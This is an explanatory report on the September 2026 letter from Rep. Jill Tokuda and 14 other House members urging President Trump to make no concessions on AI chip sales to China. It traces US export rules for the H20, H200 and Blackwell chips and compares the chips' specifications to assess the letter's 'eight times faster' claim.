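# The September 2026 House Democrats' letter urging Trump not to make concessions on AI chip sales to China

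## Which AI chips could US companies sell to China by September 2026?

In September 2026 Representative Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, led a letter asking President Donald Trump to make no concessions on sales of advanced AI chips to China in his talks with Chinese leader Xi Jinping. Fourteen other members of Congress joined it, including Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. Tokuda also sits on that committee. Xi came to Washington on a state visit that month.

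An advanced AI chip is a processor built to train and run large AI models, powerful enough that exporting it to China needs a US licence. Nvidia is the leading supplier, and AMD is its main American rival. By the time of Xi's visit, Nvidia could sell selected Chinese companies the H200, a strong chip from its older Hopper generation, if the US government licensed the sale. It could not sell them chips from the newer Blackwell generation. The US had changed its rules several times in eighteen months, mostly to allow more sales.

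### What the chips do

A large AI model is a file of many billions of numbers, called weights. Developers train it by passing enormous amounts of text or other data through it and adjusting the weights after each batch to improve its predictions. Nearly all of this work is multiplication, and an AI chip can do a vast number of multiplications at once. Developers link thousands of chips and run them for weeks or months, so the speed of the connections between them also matters.

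Running a trained model takes chips too. For each word or so the model writes, the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory and multiply by them again. A chip with fast memory can therefore be useful for running models for customers even when its arithmetic is fairly slow.

The number of chips limits what a country's developers can attempt. A training run that takes 100 days on 10,000 chips would take almost three years on 1,000, and competitors would have moved on to newer models by then. Companies also need the same chips to run experiments and serve paying users, so a company that is short of chips has to choose between building its next model and selling its current one.

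China makes its own AI chips, notably at Huawei, but they lag behind Nvidia's. *Top Senate Democrats Sound Alarm on Administration’s Decision* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2025) summarises a letter in which five senior Senate Democrats argued for restriction, saying that limits on leading-edge chips had been "the defining barrier" to China reaching parity in AI. The Trump administration has not really disputed that chips matter, but its officials argue that selling China some American chips weakens the incentive for Chinese companies to build better ones.

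### How an export licence works

Export controls forbid sending certain goods or technology abroad, or require government permission to do so. An export licence is the Commerce Department's permission for a particular controlled sale. The exporter applies to the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), describing the product, the buyer and the intended use. BIS and other agencies review the application and may attach conditions, such as a limit on the number of chips.

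Which chips US companies can sell depends largely on the standard officials use to review licence applications. Under a "presumption of denial", officials start from a refusal, and the applicant has to overcome it. Under "case-by-case" review, they judge each application without a presumption either way. The standard also affects whether companies apply. When BIS moved some chips from presumption of denial to case-by-case review in January 2026, it expected about 100 more applications a year. A licence permits a sale but does not oblige a Chinese company to buy the chips or the Chinese government to let them in.

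BIS draws its main powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which covers goods with both civilian and military uses. The Act lets the executive branch list controlled items, prohibit unauthorised exports and require licences. Officials can cite its statement of policy, in section 1752, to support either blocking or approving a chip sale. The government is to restrict items that would contribute significantly to another country's military potential and so harm US security. But it is also to use controls only as far as necessary, after considering the effect on the US economy, and to protect American leadership in technology, which the Act ties to competitiveness in world markets.

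ECRA also exempts BIS from the usual requirement to publish a draft rule and wait for public comment, so a president who changes chip export policy can have a new rule in force within weeks.

### The H20, from ban to revenue share

President Joe Biden's administration imposed the first broad limits in October 2022. They covered Nvidia's best chips of the time, the A100 and H100, and Nvidia responded with two versions for China, the A800 and H800, that had slower links between chips. A second set of rules in October 2023 restricted those too. Nvidia then produced the H20, which had much slower arithmetic but fast memory. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Sees $5.5 Billion Hit From Trump China Curbs* (2025) describes the H20 as "explicitly designed to comply with previous US curbs".

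On April 9, 2025, the Trump administration told Nvidia that the H20, too, now needed a licence. The administration said Chinese buyers might use the chips in a supercomputer or divert them to one, according to Nvidia's filing to investors (Nvidia, 2025). The new requirement applied to any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or its interconnect bandwidth (the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips), two features that earlier limits had left largely unrestricted. On April 14, the government said the requirement would last indefinitely. Nellis and Freifeld reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* (Reuters) that the same restriction applied to AMD's comparable chip, the MI308.

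Nvidia had warned that the halt in H20 sales would lead to $5.5 billion in charges. In its results for the quarter, Nvidia (2025) recorded $4.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments. It had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter before the halt.

Three months later the administration reversed itself and assured Nvidia that H20 shipments could resume. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes the change as quiet, but the five Democratic senators objected in a letter dated July 28. They pointed out that in April the same administration had treated China's access to the chips as a serious security risk. They also objected that the administration had changed course during trade talks without consulting Congress, and they did not want the White House to hand over technological advantages "as if they are concessions in a trade negotiation". Tokuda's letter raised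 the same concern fourteen months later.

In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from these sales in China. Fortune (2025) reported at the end of that month that no regulation had put the arrangement into effect. On Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), executives said that officials had begun reviewing H20 applications in late July and that a few Chinese customers now had licences, but that Nvidia had shipped nothing under them.

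By then China was also an obstacle to sales. Beijing opened a security investigation into the H20, which the South China Morning Post describes as leading to a de facto import ban. From then on, sales needed the agreement of both governments, and for most of the following year Beijing was more reluctant than Washington.

### The H200 decision

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue. He wrote that the Commerce Department was "finalizing the details" of similar terms for AMD and Intel (Fortune, 2025).

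Hours before the decision was announced, the Justice Department said it had broken up a smuggling network that had sent at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s out of the country. It described such chips as integral to modern military applications. In January a group of House members cited both announcements in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Office of Rep. Amo, 2026). They asked whether the Commerce Department had consulted the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies before the decision, and how it would collect a 25% share when ECRA forbids fees for export licences.

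BIS published the rule that carried out the announcement in mid-January 2026, and it took effect on January 15, less than six weeks after Trump's post. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moves exports to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for chips below two ceilings, one on processing power and one on memory speed. It names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as chips that fit. To qualify, an exporter has to certify that:

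- the sale will not delay any order from a customer in the United States, or take factory capacity away from chips for US users;
- exports of the chip to China and Macau, measured by computing power, will come to no more than half of what the company has shipped to US customers since the chip's launch;
- the chips are not for military, intelligence, nuclear, missile, or chemical or biological weapons purposes, and no barred party will get remote access to them (using the chips over the internet without possessing them);
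- the buyer screens its own customers, and has supplied a list of any remote users from China and seven other places, among them Russia, Iran and North Korea;
- a buyer that rents out computing power will not pass the weights of models trained on the chips to users whom the licence application did not disclose;
- the buyer has adequate physical security;
- an independent laboratory in the United States will test every shipment before it leaves, to confirm that the chips perform as the application describes.

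Some of these conditions are stricter in practice than others. American officials can check the laboratory test at home, although the laboratory may test just a sample from each batch. The volume cap leaves a lot of room for a chip that has been on the market for some time, because it counts all US sales since launch. The conditions on remote users and military use depend largely on what the Chinese buyer reports. Jon Finer, deputy national security adviser under Biden, made that criticism at a House hearing the day after the rule's release and warned of the workload for the Commerce Department. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called the customer-screening provisions "significant", according to a Reuters account of the hearing carried by BusinessWorld, *Trump’s greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*.

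David Sacks, who then led AI policy at the White House, had argued that American exports discourage Huawei and others from redoubling their efforts to catch up. Matt Pottinger, senior Asia adviser in Trump's first term, told the committee at that hearing that this was a "fantasy" and that the sales would "supercharge" China's military modernisation. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the rule in a bureau press release, arguing that controlled H200 sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem".

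The 25% charge is not in the rule itself. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) noted that the government raised tariffs at the same time on imported chips that fall under the same performance thresholds. Nvidia's chips are made in Asia and have to enter the United States for testing before they go to China, so the government can collect its share as an import tariff. Opponents dispute that this makes the charge lawful.

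The January rule eases only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. Shipments from a third country still face a presumption of denial, as do sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. The rule also does little for the older H20, which Nvidia made for China, because its eased terms apply only to chips on sale in the United States and cap exports at a share of US sales. H20 exports still depended on the July 2025 decision.

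### Licences granted, few chips delivered

By mid-May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200. Reuters, citing three people familiar with the matter, named Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com among them, along with distributors such as Lenovo and Foxconn. Each approved customer could buy up to 75,000 chips, so the licences allowed roughly 750,000 in all. A critical report from the Senate Banking Committee said the sales could be worth up to $26 billion, which is about $35,000 a chip.

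Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) dates the licences to May. Some may be older, since Lutnick told a Senate hearing in April that China's central government "has not let them, as of yet, buy the chips". The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler pressed staff to speed up the approvals.

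None of the approved buyers had received a chip when Reuters published its report on May 14. Beijing had advised companies to hold back on purchases, partly to protect its own chip industry. Routing the chips through the United States added to the reluctance, because Chinese officials worried about tampering or hidden weaknesses in the hardware.

Nvidia's H200 chips began reaching China slowly over the summer. On July 14, Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far". News also emerged that day that the US had approved three more Chinese buyers of Nvidia and AMD chips, including a unit of the telecoms manufacturer ZTE (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first deliveries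 to ByteDance and Tencent, under import permits that Beijing was granting one at a time.

Nvidia later reported $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales to China in its third quarter, though it had stopped shipping the chips by mid-November, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) was therefore too pessimistic when it described the licensed chips as not moving on September 19, just before Xi's visit. The US had already settled the question of H200 sales by then, so the concession still in question in September was the next generation of chips.

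### Blackwell

Blackwell chips exceed the ceilings in the January rule, so any application to export them to China faced a presumption of denial. This was effectively a ban, but because it was an administrative policy, the administration could revise it as it had revised its policy on the H200.

Trump had repeatedly left that possibility open. In August 2025, while defending the 15% arrangement, he told reporters that he might allow a Blackwell with its performance cut by 30% to 50%. But in an interview that November, he said the most advanced chips were for the United States alone. The same month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested that Blackwell sales could follow once Nvidia had moved several steps beyond that generation. The December post on the H200 excluded Blackwell and its successor, Rubin.

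Most of these statements judge a chip by how far it trails Nvidia's best, not by what it could do in China, so they conflict less than they seem to. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made a similar case for the H200, presenting it as one generation behind the line still under export controls, The Next Web reported in May 2026. By that reasoning, Blackwell becomes saleable with time. In November 2026, after Tokuda's letter, Trump told Fox News that he would allow Blackwell sales "in two years or three years", by which time Nvidia would have something better (*Trump says Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips to China in three years*, 2026). When reporters asked on November 29 whether China should have Blackwell now, he said no, according to Kommersant's *Трамп* (2026).

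Chinese companies may have obtained some Blackwells anyway. *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US officials feared their overseas subsidiaries had bought the chips through a gap in the rules, and that BIS issued guidance on May 31, 2026 to close it. At the July hearing, Republican congressman Bill Huizenga criticized the guidance because it seemed to let the companies keep the chips they already had.

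### Busan and Beijing

Trump and Xi had met twice in the year before the letter. Before their meeting in Busan, South Korea, on October 30, 2025, Trump said he expected to discuss Blackwell. Afterwards he told reporters that chips had come up but Blackwell had not, and that China would talk to Nvidia about chips. As part of a deal reached at the meeting, the United States suspended for a year a new rule extending its export restrictions to companies majority-owned by blacklisted firms. In return, China paused some of its newer limits on exports of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and motors. In the H200 announcement less than six weeks later, Trump wrote that he had informed Xi and that Xi had responded positively.

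Accounts differ on whether chips were discussed at the Beijing summit of May 14 and 15, 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Greer* (2026) summarises an interview in which Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, denied that the two sides had discussed export controls on chips and said that H200 purchases were for China to decide. Tom's Hardware's *Trump says China is blocking Nvidia H200 purchases despite US approval* reports that Trump told reporters on the flight home that the H200 had come up, and that China "chose not to" approve purchases because "they want to develop their own". Both men may have been right, since Greer spoke on the morning of the second day, before the summit was over, and discussing whether China will buy a licensed chip is not quite the same as negotiating export controls. Still, Huang had joined the president's plane in Alaska at Trump's invitation, which suggests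 that chips may have been on the agenda.

The day before that summit, Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP published *Select Committee Democrats Outline Priorities Ahead of Trump–Xi Meeting in Beijing* (2026), in which Tokuda called for a "clear red line" against giving away chips or bargaining away American leadership in semiconductors. At a hearing in July, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on House Foreign Affairs, complained that the Commerce Department had added no Chinese company to an export blacklist since October, the month of the Busan meeting, and called it the longest such gap in more than a decade. AsiaOne's account of the hearing also reported that the department had held off listing more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security risks, including the AI developer DeepSeek, as the administration tried to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

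White House spokesman Kush Desai rejected this reading, telling Roll Call during Xi's visit that the administration had put in place "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history". The following rules applied to the chips at issue at that time.

| Chip | Status in September 2026 | Date of the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20, AMD MI308 | US willing to license sales; Beijing had in effect shut out the H20 | Stopped April 2025, reversed July 2025 |
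| Nvidia H200, AMD MI325X | Case-by-case licences; about ten Chinese buyers cleared for the H200 by May, more in July | Announced December 8, 2025; rule in force January 15, 2026 |
| Nvidia Blackwell | Presumption of denial; no approved sales | Left out of the December 2025 announcement and above the January 2026 ceilings |

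## What did the letter ask for, and who signed it?

Tokuda and 14 other members of Congress asked Trump not to make any concessions on advanced AI chip sales to China and to maintain strict export controls. They argued that the best American chips would greatly strengthen China in AI, so the United States should keep them for its own users and its allies. The public knows about the letter through Tokuda's press release. The fullest account, Maui Now's *Tokuda urges President Trump to protect America’s AI advantage* (2026), follows that release closely and has nearly the same opening sentence.

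Targeted News Service, which redistributes congressional press releases, carried Tokuda's release on September 23, the day before Trump and Xi were due to meet at the White House. PBS News' *Trump and Xi Jinping will hold talks in Washington on trade, AI* (2026) listed AI among the topics for the talks. Maui Now published its report on September 27, three days after the talks, but still described them as upcoming.

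The letter may be a few days older than the release. On September 23, Targeted News Service also carried a letter to Trump from John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee, which was dated September 18. Tokuda therefore finished her letter by September 23 and may have sent it earlier.

### What the signers wanted Trump to do

The signers objected to "potential" concessions, probably because they did not know what Trump might offer. Before the Beijing summit in May, Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP had complained that the administration had neither consulted Congress nor said publicly what it would give up. In September, Tokuda and Khanna were still arguing against concessions in general rather than a particular offer.

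Trump could have made a concession on chips by approving a slowed-down Blackwell, an idea he had raised in August 2025, or by having BIS raise the ceilings in its January rule until the full chip fit under them. He could also have promised to keep more Chinese companies off the export blacklists. The signers warned that any loophole or exception in the controls would directly threaten American economic stability and national defence. By that standard, a slowed-down Blackwell would be as objectionable as the full chip.

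The signers made a milder request about chips that China could already buy. They asked Trump to maintain strict controls, and the controls in force by September allowed case-by-case licences for the H200. Maui Now reports no demand that he revoke the January rule or cancel H200 licences, although other Democrats had attacked both. Trump could have met the request by leaving the rules as they were, so the letter's influence is hard to judge. Even if he kept Blackwell out of the talks, he might have done so for his own reasons rather than on the signers' advice.

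The signers appealed to ECRA, which leaves these decisions to the executive branch. Trump could have acted on their request without a vote in Congress, but he was also free to ignore it, since a letter from 15 members has no legal force. ECRA's statement of policy can support approving a sale as well as blocking one, so it does not settle the argument in the signers' favour. They also argued that keeping the chips would strengthen the country's "economic and national security advantages". Maui Now's account includes no estimate of the sales that Nvidia would lose.

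### The argument step by step

Set out in order, the signers' reasoning runs as follows:

1. Next-generation chips such as Nvidia's Blackwell run up to eight times faster than the older processors that China has been able to buy.
2. Giving China the best American chips would therefore "exponentially increase their capacity to dominate the AI race".
3. The United States must not let China dominate that race.
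4. Keeping the most advanced chips for domestic use, and for allies and partners, is "an effective way to slow down China's AI progress". It also strengthens the United States.
5. Loopholes or exceptions in the controls would undo this protection and threaten the American economy and national defence.
6. Conclusion: Trump should make no concessions on advanced chips in his talks with Xi, and should maintain strict export controls.

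The signers did not number these steps, and the "therefore" between the speed of the chips and China's capacity is an interpretation of their argument. Few people in Washington would dispute that the United States should stay ahead of China in AI. The disagreement is mostly about what the chips would do for China and whether withholding them works.

In mathematics, a quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every period, such as by doubling each year. The signers probably used the word loosely to mean a very large increase. That is enough for their conclusion only if chips are the main limit on Chinese developers. If a shortage of electricity or engineers limits them more, faster chips would help them less than the signers expected.

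The letter's argument relies most on the claim that withholding chips slows China, which is also the claim the administration had disputed. If Sacks was right that American exports weaken Huawei's drive to catch up, a ban might slow Chinese AI developers now but help Chinese chipmakers later, and the overall effect would depend on how long each of these took. The claim also assumes that the controls stop Chinese companies from using the chips. A company that can buy smuggled Blackwells, or rent them in another country, loses less when Washington refuses a licence.

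Keeping chips "for domestic use" directly helps American buyers only when chips are scarce. If Nvidia can sell every chip it can get made, each chip sent to China leaves an American company waiting for one. Nvidia would lose a customer under a ban even if it had chips to spare, but nobody else would get an extra chip. The January rule on the H200 already addressed a version of this concern. The signers also wanted allies and partners to have the chips, so Nvidia could go on exporting to most of its large foreign markets.

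The conclusion also holds only if the harm from selling the chips would exceed any benefit Xi could offer in return, a step that does not appear in Maui Now's account. The Busan deal had shown that Beijing would give something for looser controls. A negotiator might think it fair to trade a small number of Blackwells for a longer pause in China's restrictions on rare earths, which American manufacturers need. The signers' position rules out that trade whatever the quantities.

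The wording is also weak because "very best" and "most advanced" are relative terms, and a chip stops fitting them when a better one arrives. Trump used a similar standard in November 2026, when he suggested that Blackwell could go to China in a few years. A president could follow that plan and still keep the most advanced chips at home. The "eight times" comparison gives the signers a stronger argument against that plan, because it measures Blackwell against the chips China already has. By that measure, Blackwell could still be a large gain for China years after Nvidia had replaced it.

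### The signers

Tokuda has represented Hawaii's second congressional district, which includes Maui, since 2023. Maui Now names only her and Khanna, a Californian, as signers, along with 13 other members of Congress it does not name. It says that Tokuda led "House Democrats" in the letter, which suggests that no Republican signed. Fifteen signers would be a small share of the more than 200 Democrats in the House, but Khanna's post on the Select Committee adds to the letter's standing.

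Khanna was also campaigning that week for an AI safety agreement with China, and a larger group of House Democrats asked Trump for talks with China on AI (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China*, 2026).

Tokuda had tried to keep Taiwan out of a summit four months earlier. On May 12, two days before Trump and Xi met in Beijing, she introduced a resolution with Moolenaar and Khanna reaffirming the US position that Taiwan's future must be decided peacefully and that any use of force or coercion against the island is unacceptable. She said that "our commitment to Taiwan is not a bargaining chip", according to Maui Now's *US Rep. Tokuda joins bipartisan effort to keep Taiwan off the table*. The resolution rested partly on the Six Assurances, a set of US commitments on Taiwan that includes not consulting Beijing before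 selling Taiwan arms.

Trump soon said that Xi had pressed him in Beijing about the arms sales, and he later called a pending package worth up to $14 billion a "negotiating chip", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Republican China committee chair urges tough Trump line with Xi* (2026). The principle behind the resolution was that some things matter too much to American security for a president to trade them, and in September Tokuda applied it to AI chips.

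Moolenaar backed the Taiwan resolution from the start, and Capitol Releases lists several more Republican cosponsors, including Ashley Hinson of Iowa and Rob Wittman of Virginia. They could back it without criticising Trump because it restated a policy that presidents of both parties had followed for decades. The letter on chip concessions came closer to a rebuke, since Trump had already loosened the controls twice. Its lack of Republican signatures does not mean that Republicans in Congress wanted more sales to China, since the most senior Republican on the Select Committee was asking for tighter limits.

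### Other demands before the summit

ABC News' *Trump is giving China's Xi a warm welcome* (2026) reported on September 23 that Congress was much less welcoming of Xi's visit than the White House was. Members of Congress mentioned chips in several of their demands that month, as they had before the Busan meeting a year earlier.

| Who and when | Request on AI chips and technology | Other requests |
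|---|---|---|
| Schumer and 11 other Senate Democrats, October 2025 | Criticised the weakening of chip controls; no chip demand among the three listed requests | Keep limits on investment to and from China; refuse to "oppose" Taiwan's independence |
| Schumer, on the Senate floor, mid-September 2026 | Declare that blocking China's access to the most advanced chips is non-negotiable | Block chipmaking equipment too |
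| Moolenaar, September 18, 2026 | Redouble efforts to keep American AI technology from China | Do the same for chipmaking technology; take a hard line on Iran, Taiwan and detained Americans |
| Schumer and Warren, with Kim, September 23, 2026 | Draw a hard line; set export policy by law | Keep Nvidia's chief executive out of the talks |
| Tokuda, Khanna and 13 others, by September 23, 2026 | Make no concessions; maintain strict controls | None reported |

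Tokuda asked Trump to maintain the controls, while Moolenaar wanted the government to do more to stop China from getting American AI technology, a term that can cover software as well as chips. Moolenaar also urged Trump to confront Xi over reports that Chinese entities had helped Iran aim strikes that killed American troops, and to reject Chinese objections to arms sales to Taiwan "out of hand". Tokuda's letter was narrower and named the product it was about, which made it easier to tell afterwards whether Trump had done what she asked.

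Moolenaar and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, both addressed the machines that make chips, which the published account of Tokuda's letter does not mention. The omission matters for the argument about slowing China down because, if Chinese factories could buy the best American and allied machines, they could in time make more of the chips that Washington refuses to sell. A ban on Blackwell would then achieve less each year.

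In a Senate floor speech the week before the summit, Schumer urged Trump to "draw a line in the sand" before meeting Xi, according to IANS's *US lawmakers urge Trump to press China on detained Americans, AI chips* (2026). He also argued that continued chip sales could weaken America's technological and security advantages, as *Schumer urges Trump to block advanced AI chip sales to China* (2026) reported. Nvidia could then sell China only older advanced chips, such as the H200, so he was objecting to existing policy as well as to anything Trump might concede to Xi.

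At a September 23 news conference with fellow Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts and Andy Kim of New Jersey, Schumer said Trump "could take action today" to keep advanced AI hardware and software from China. The senators were also pressing Republicans for votes on export control bills. Two of the bills had Republican lead sponsors, Tom Cotton of Arkansas and Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, which, like Moolenaar's letter, is evidence that some Republicans wanted tighter limits than Trump did.

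Part of Warren's objection, Roll Call reported, was that Congress should set AI export policy by law and that Jensen Huang "should be nowhere near the negotiating table" during Xi's visit. Huang had travelled with Trump to the Beijing summit in May. Nvidia has said in the past that the Chinese military has not bought its chips and that the H200 licences attracted little interest. H200 sales in China made up less than 1% of its data centre revenue in the second quarter. This suggests that existing sales were bringing little benefit to either side by then, but it doesn't show how many Blackwells Chinese companies would buy if they could.

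### The Senate letter before Busan

Tokuda's letter closely resembled one that 12 Democratic senators sent Trump in October 2025, the week of the Busan meeting. That letter, led by Schumer and Catherine Cortez Masto of Nevada, urged him not to "negotiate away" the security of the United States and its allies. In their announcement, Senate Democrats said AI chips should never be a bargaining chip with the Chinese Communist Party.

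Yet none of the three requests listed in the announcement was about chips. The senators asked Trump to refuse looser rules on Chinese investment in the United States, to protect a Treasury programme that screens American investment in sensitive Chinese technology, and to reject any request from Xi for a statement that the United States "opposes" Taiwan's independence. Chips appeared as an example of a concession Trump had already made, alongside his administration's decision to bar Taiwan's president from a planned stopover.

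The senators were responding to demands that Beijing had reportedly made. *Letter to POTUS re PRC Trade Negotiations* (Office of Senator Cortez Masto, 2025) cites a Bloomberg report that China was urging Trump to lift security restrictions and a Wall Street Journal report that Xi wanted the statement on Taiwan. Chips were among the examples in the senators' letter and became the main subject of the request in September 2026. The H200 decision, which came between the two letters, gave Tokuda a more recent reason to fear a concession on chips and showed that the senators' letter had done little to restrain Trump.

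### The White House reply

The White House answered Schumer on the day of his news conference. In an emailed statement to Roll Call, spokesman Kush Desai accused "these same Democrats" of standing by while the Biden administration "freely let critical technologies flow overseas". His claim about the rigour of Trump's export controls came from the same statement.

Desai was partly right about Biden's record, but he overstated his case. Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800 under Biden, but the Biden administration later restricted both chips, so the technology was not flowing freely. Desai's claim about rigour is also hard to reconcile with Trump's decision to ease the rules for the H200.

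Desai defended the administration's record, but the parts of his statement that Roll Call quoted contain no promise about Blackwell or about what Trump would offer Xi the next day. The dispute continued after the talks. On September 25, IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash* (2026) described a sharp divide among senators over Trump's dealings with Xi, including over AI.

The White House does not appear to have answered Tokuda publicly by early December. The closest thing to an answer is what Trump said about Blackwell in November, when he was responding to journalists' questions rather than to the letter.

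## Are Nvidia's Blackwell chips eight times faster than those sold to China?

The signers warned that chips like Blackwell run up to eight times faster than older processors sold to China. Maui Now's account doesn't name the older processor or give a source for the figure, and the ratio depends heavily on which chip they meant. In raw arithmetic, the standard Blackwell chip, the B200, is about 15 times as fast as the H20 but only 2.3 times as fast as the H200. The ratio to the H200 is close to eight when the stronger B300 runs a model in a compact number format that the H200 lacks. The ratio is also close to eight when Blackwell is compared with the A800, which Nvidia sold to China before the October 2023 rules.

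### What "faster" can mean

Chipmakers usually quote a chip's speed in trillions of arithmetic operations per second. That speed depends on precision, the number of bits (binary digits) the chip uses for each number. Halving the bits makes each number coarser but typically lets the chip do twice as many operations per second. Developers mostly train models with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. A finished model works well enough with coarser numbers, so companies often convert it to a shorter format before customers use it. According to Qualcomm (2025), which makes phone chips, this makes the model smaller and more efficient to run, but the chip has to support the shorter format to get the full benefit. Blackwell can calculate with 4-bit numbers, but according to *NVIDIA H200 SXM*, a reference page from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, the H200 cannot.

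Data sheets often list doubled speeds that rely on "sparsity". Some chips can skip part of the work when half of a model's weights are zeros in a regular pattern, but the doubled speed applies only to models with that pattern. Nvidia lists the H200 at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second with sparsity, so its ordinary, or "dense", speed is about 990. Comparing a new chip's sparse speed with an old chip's dense speed would double the apparent gap.

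A chip's performance depends on memory bandwidth as well as arithmetic speed, especially when running models. The links between chips also matter when a model is too large for one chip. Nvidia also sells Blackwell in racks that connect 72 chips so closely that they work almost as a single machine, and some of the company's boldest comparisons are between whole racks and older servers.

The table gives dense speeds for two chips that the US has been willing to license for China and two that it has not. The H20's speeds and memory come from TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024*, and TrendForce, a market research firm, gives the same speeds.

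| | H20 | H200 | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | 148 | 990 | 2,250 | 2,500 |
| 8-bit speed | 296 | 1,979 | 4,500 | 5,000 |
| 4-bit speed | not supported | not supported | 9,000 | 15,000 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 96 | 141 | 186 | 288 |
| Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | 4,000 | 4,800 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Link speed (gigabytes per second) | 900 | 900 | 1,800 | 1,800 |

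The B200's speeds come from AnandTech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced*, and the B300's from the supercomputing engineer Glenn Lockwood. Both chips come in several versions. The B300 column describes the version in Nvidia's 72-chip racks, which performs 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second. Verda, a cloud company, lists the version for ordinary servers at 14,000 trillion.

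### How US rules score a chip

US rules rank chips by total processing performance (TPP), which combines speed and precision in one number. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. Data sheets count that as two operations, hence the 2 in the formula. In practice, TPP is the speed on the data sheet multiplied by the number of bits. The rule uses dense speeds, and if a chip scores differently at different precisions, the highest score counts:

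- H20: 296 × 8 = 2,368
- H200: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832
- B200: 4,500 × 8 = 36,000
- B300: 15,000 × 4 = 60,000

Multiplying by the bit length stops a chip from scoring higher just because it works with shorter numbers. The B200 scores 36,000 at 16, 8 or 4 bits, because its speed doubles each time the length halves. The B300 scores 40,000 at 16 or 8 bits but 60,000 at 4, because Nvidia gave it extra capacity for 4-bit work.

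Nvidia deliberately designed the H20 to score below the October 2023 limits. Those limits covered some data centre chips starting at a TPP of 2,400, and the H20's TPP is 2,368. They also covered chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if their TPP per square millimetre of silicon was high enough, with the lowest cut-off at 3.2. The H20's figure is about 2.9 per square millimetre if it uses the same 814-square-millimetre piece of silicon as the H100.

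The Bureau of Industry and Security set much higher ceilings in January 2026, when it made H200 sales possible. A chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is about a quarter below both ceilings. AMD's MI325X scores 20,800, just under the limit, according to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*. The B200 exceeds the TPP ceiling by about 70% and the memory ceiling by 23%, while the B300 has almost three times the permitted TPP score.

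These scores also help gauge the slowed-down Blackwell that Trump suggested in August 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Trump may allow Nvidia to ship hobbled current-gen Blackwell AI GPUs* calculated that the B100, a lower-power Blackwell, would manage 900 trillion 16-bit operations per second if Nvidia halved its performance. Its TPP would then be 14,400, a little less than the H200's. By this measure, the halved B100 would have been a smaller concession than the one Trump made that December, although its 4-bit capability would still have made it attractive for running models. The B30A, a Blackwell chip that Nvidia planned for China with half the B300's performance, would score about 30,000 and exceed the ceiling.

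### The ratio for each pair of chips

Dividing the figures for the Blackwell chips by those for the older ones gives very different answers:

| Measure | B200 / H20 | B300 / H20 | B200 / H200 | B300 / H200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic at 16 or 8 bits | 15.2 | 16.9 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 4-bit on Blackwell, 8-bit on the older chip | 30.4 | 50.7 | 4.5 | 7.6 |
| TPP | 15.2 | 25.3 | 2.3 | 3.8 |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
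| Link speed | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

If the signers meant the H20, "up to eight times" understates Blackwell's advantage in arithmetic and overstates its advantage in memory. If they meant the H200, the figure is roughly right only for the B300 at 4-bit precision.

The choice of older chip matters because the H200 is far stronger than the H20. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* puts the H200's processing power at more than six times the H20's, and the ratio of their TPP scores is 6.7. Moving from the H200 to the B300 would multiply the score by 3.8. Trump's approval of the H200 therefore raised the score of the best Nvidia chip that China could legally buy by a larger factor than approving the B300 would now. The letter's eightfold gap makes the remaining step sound larger than it is for most work.

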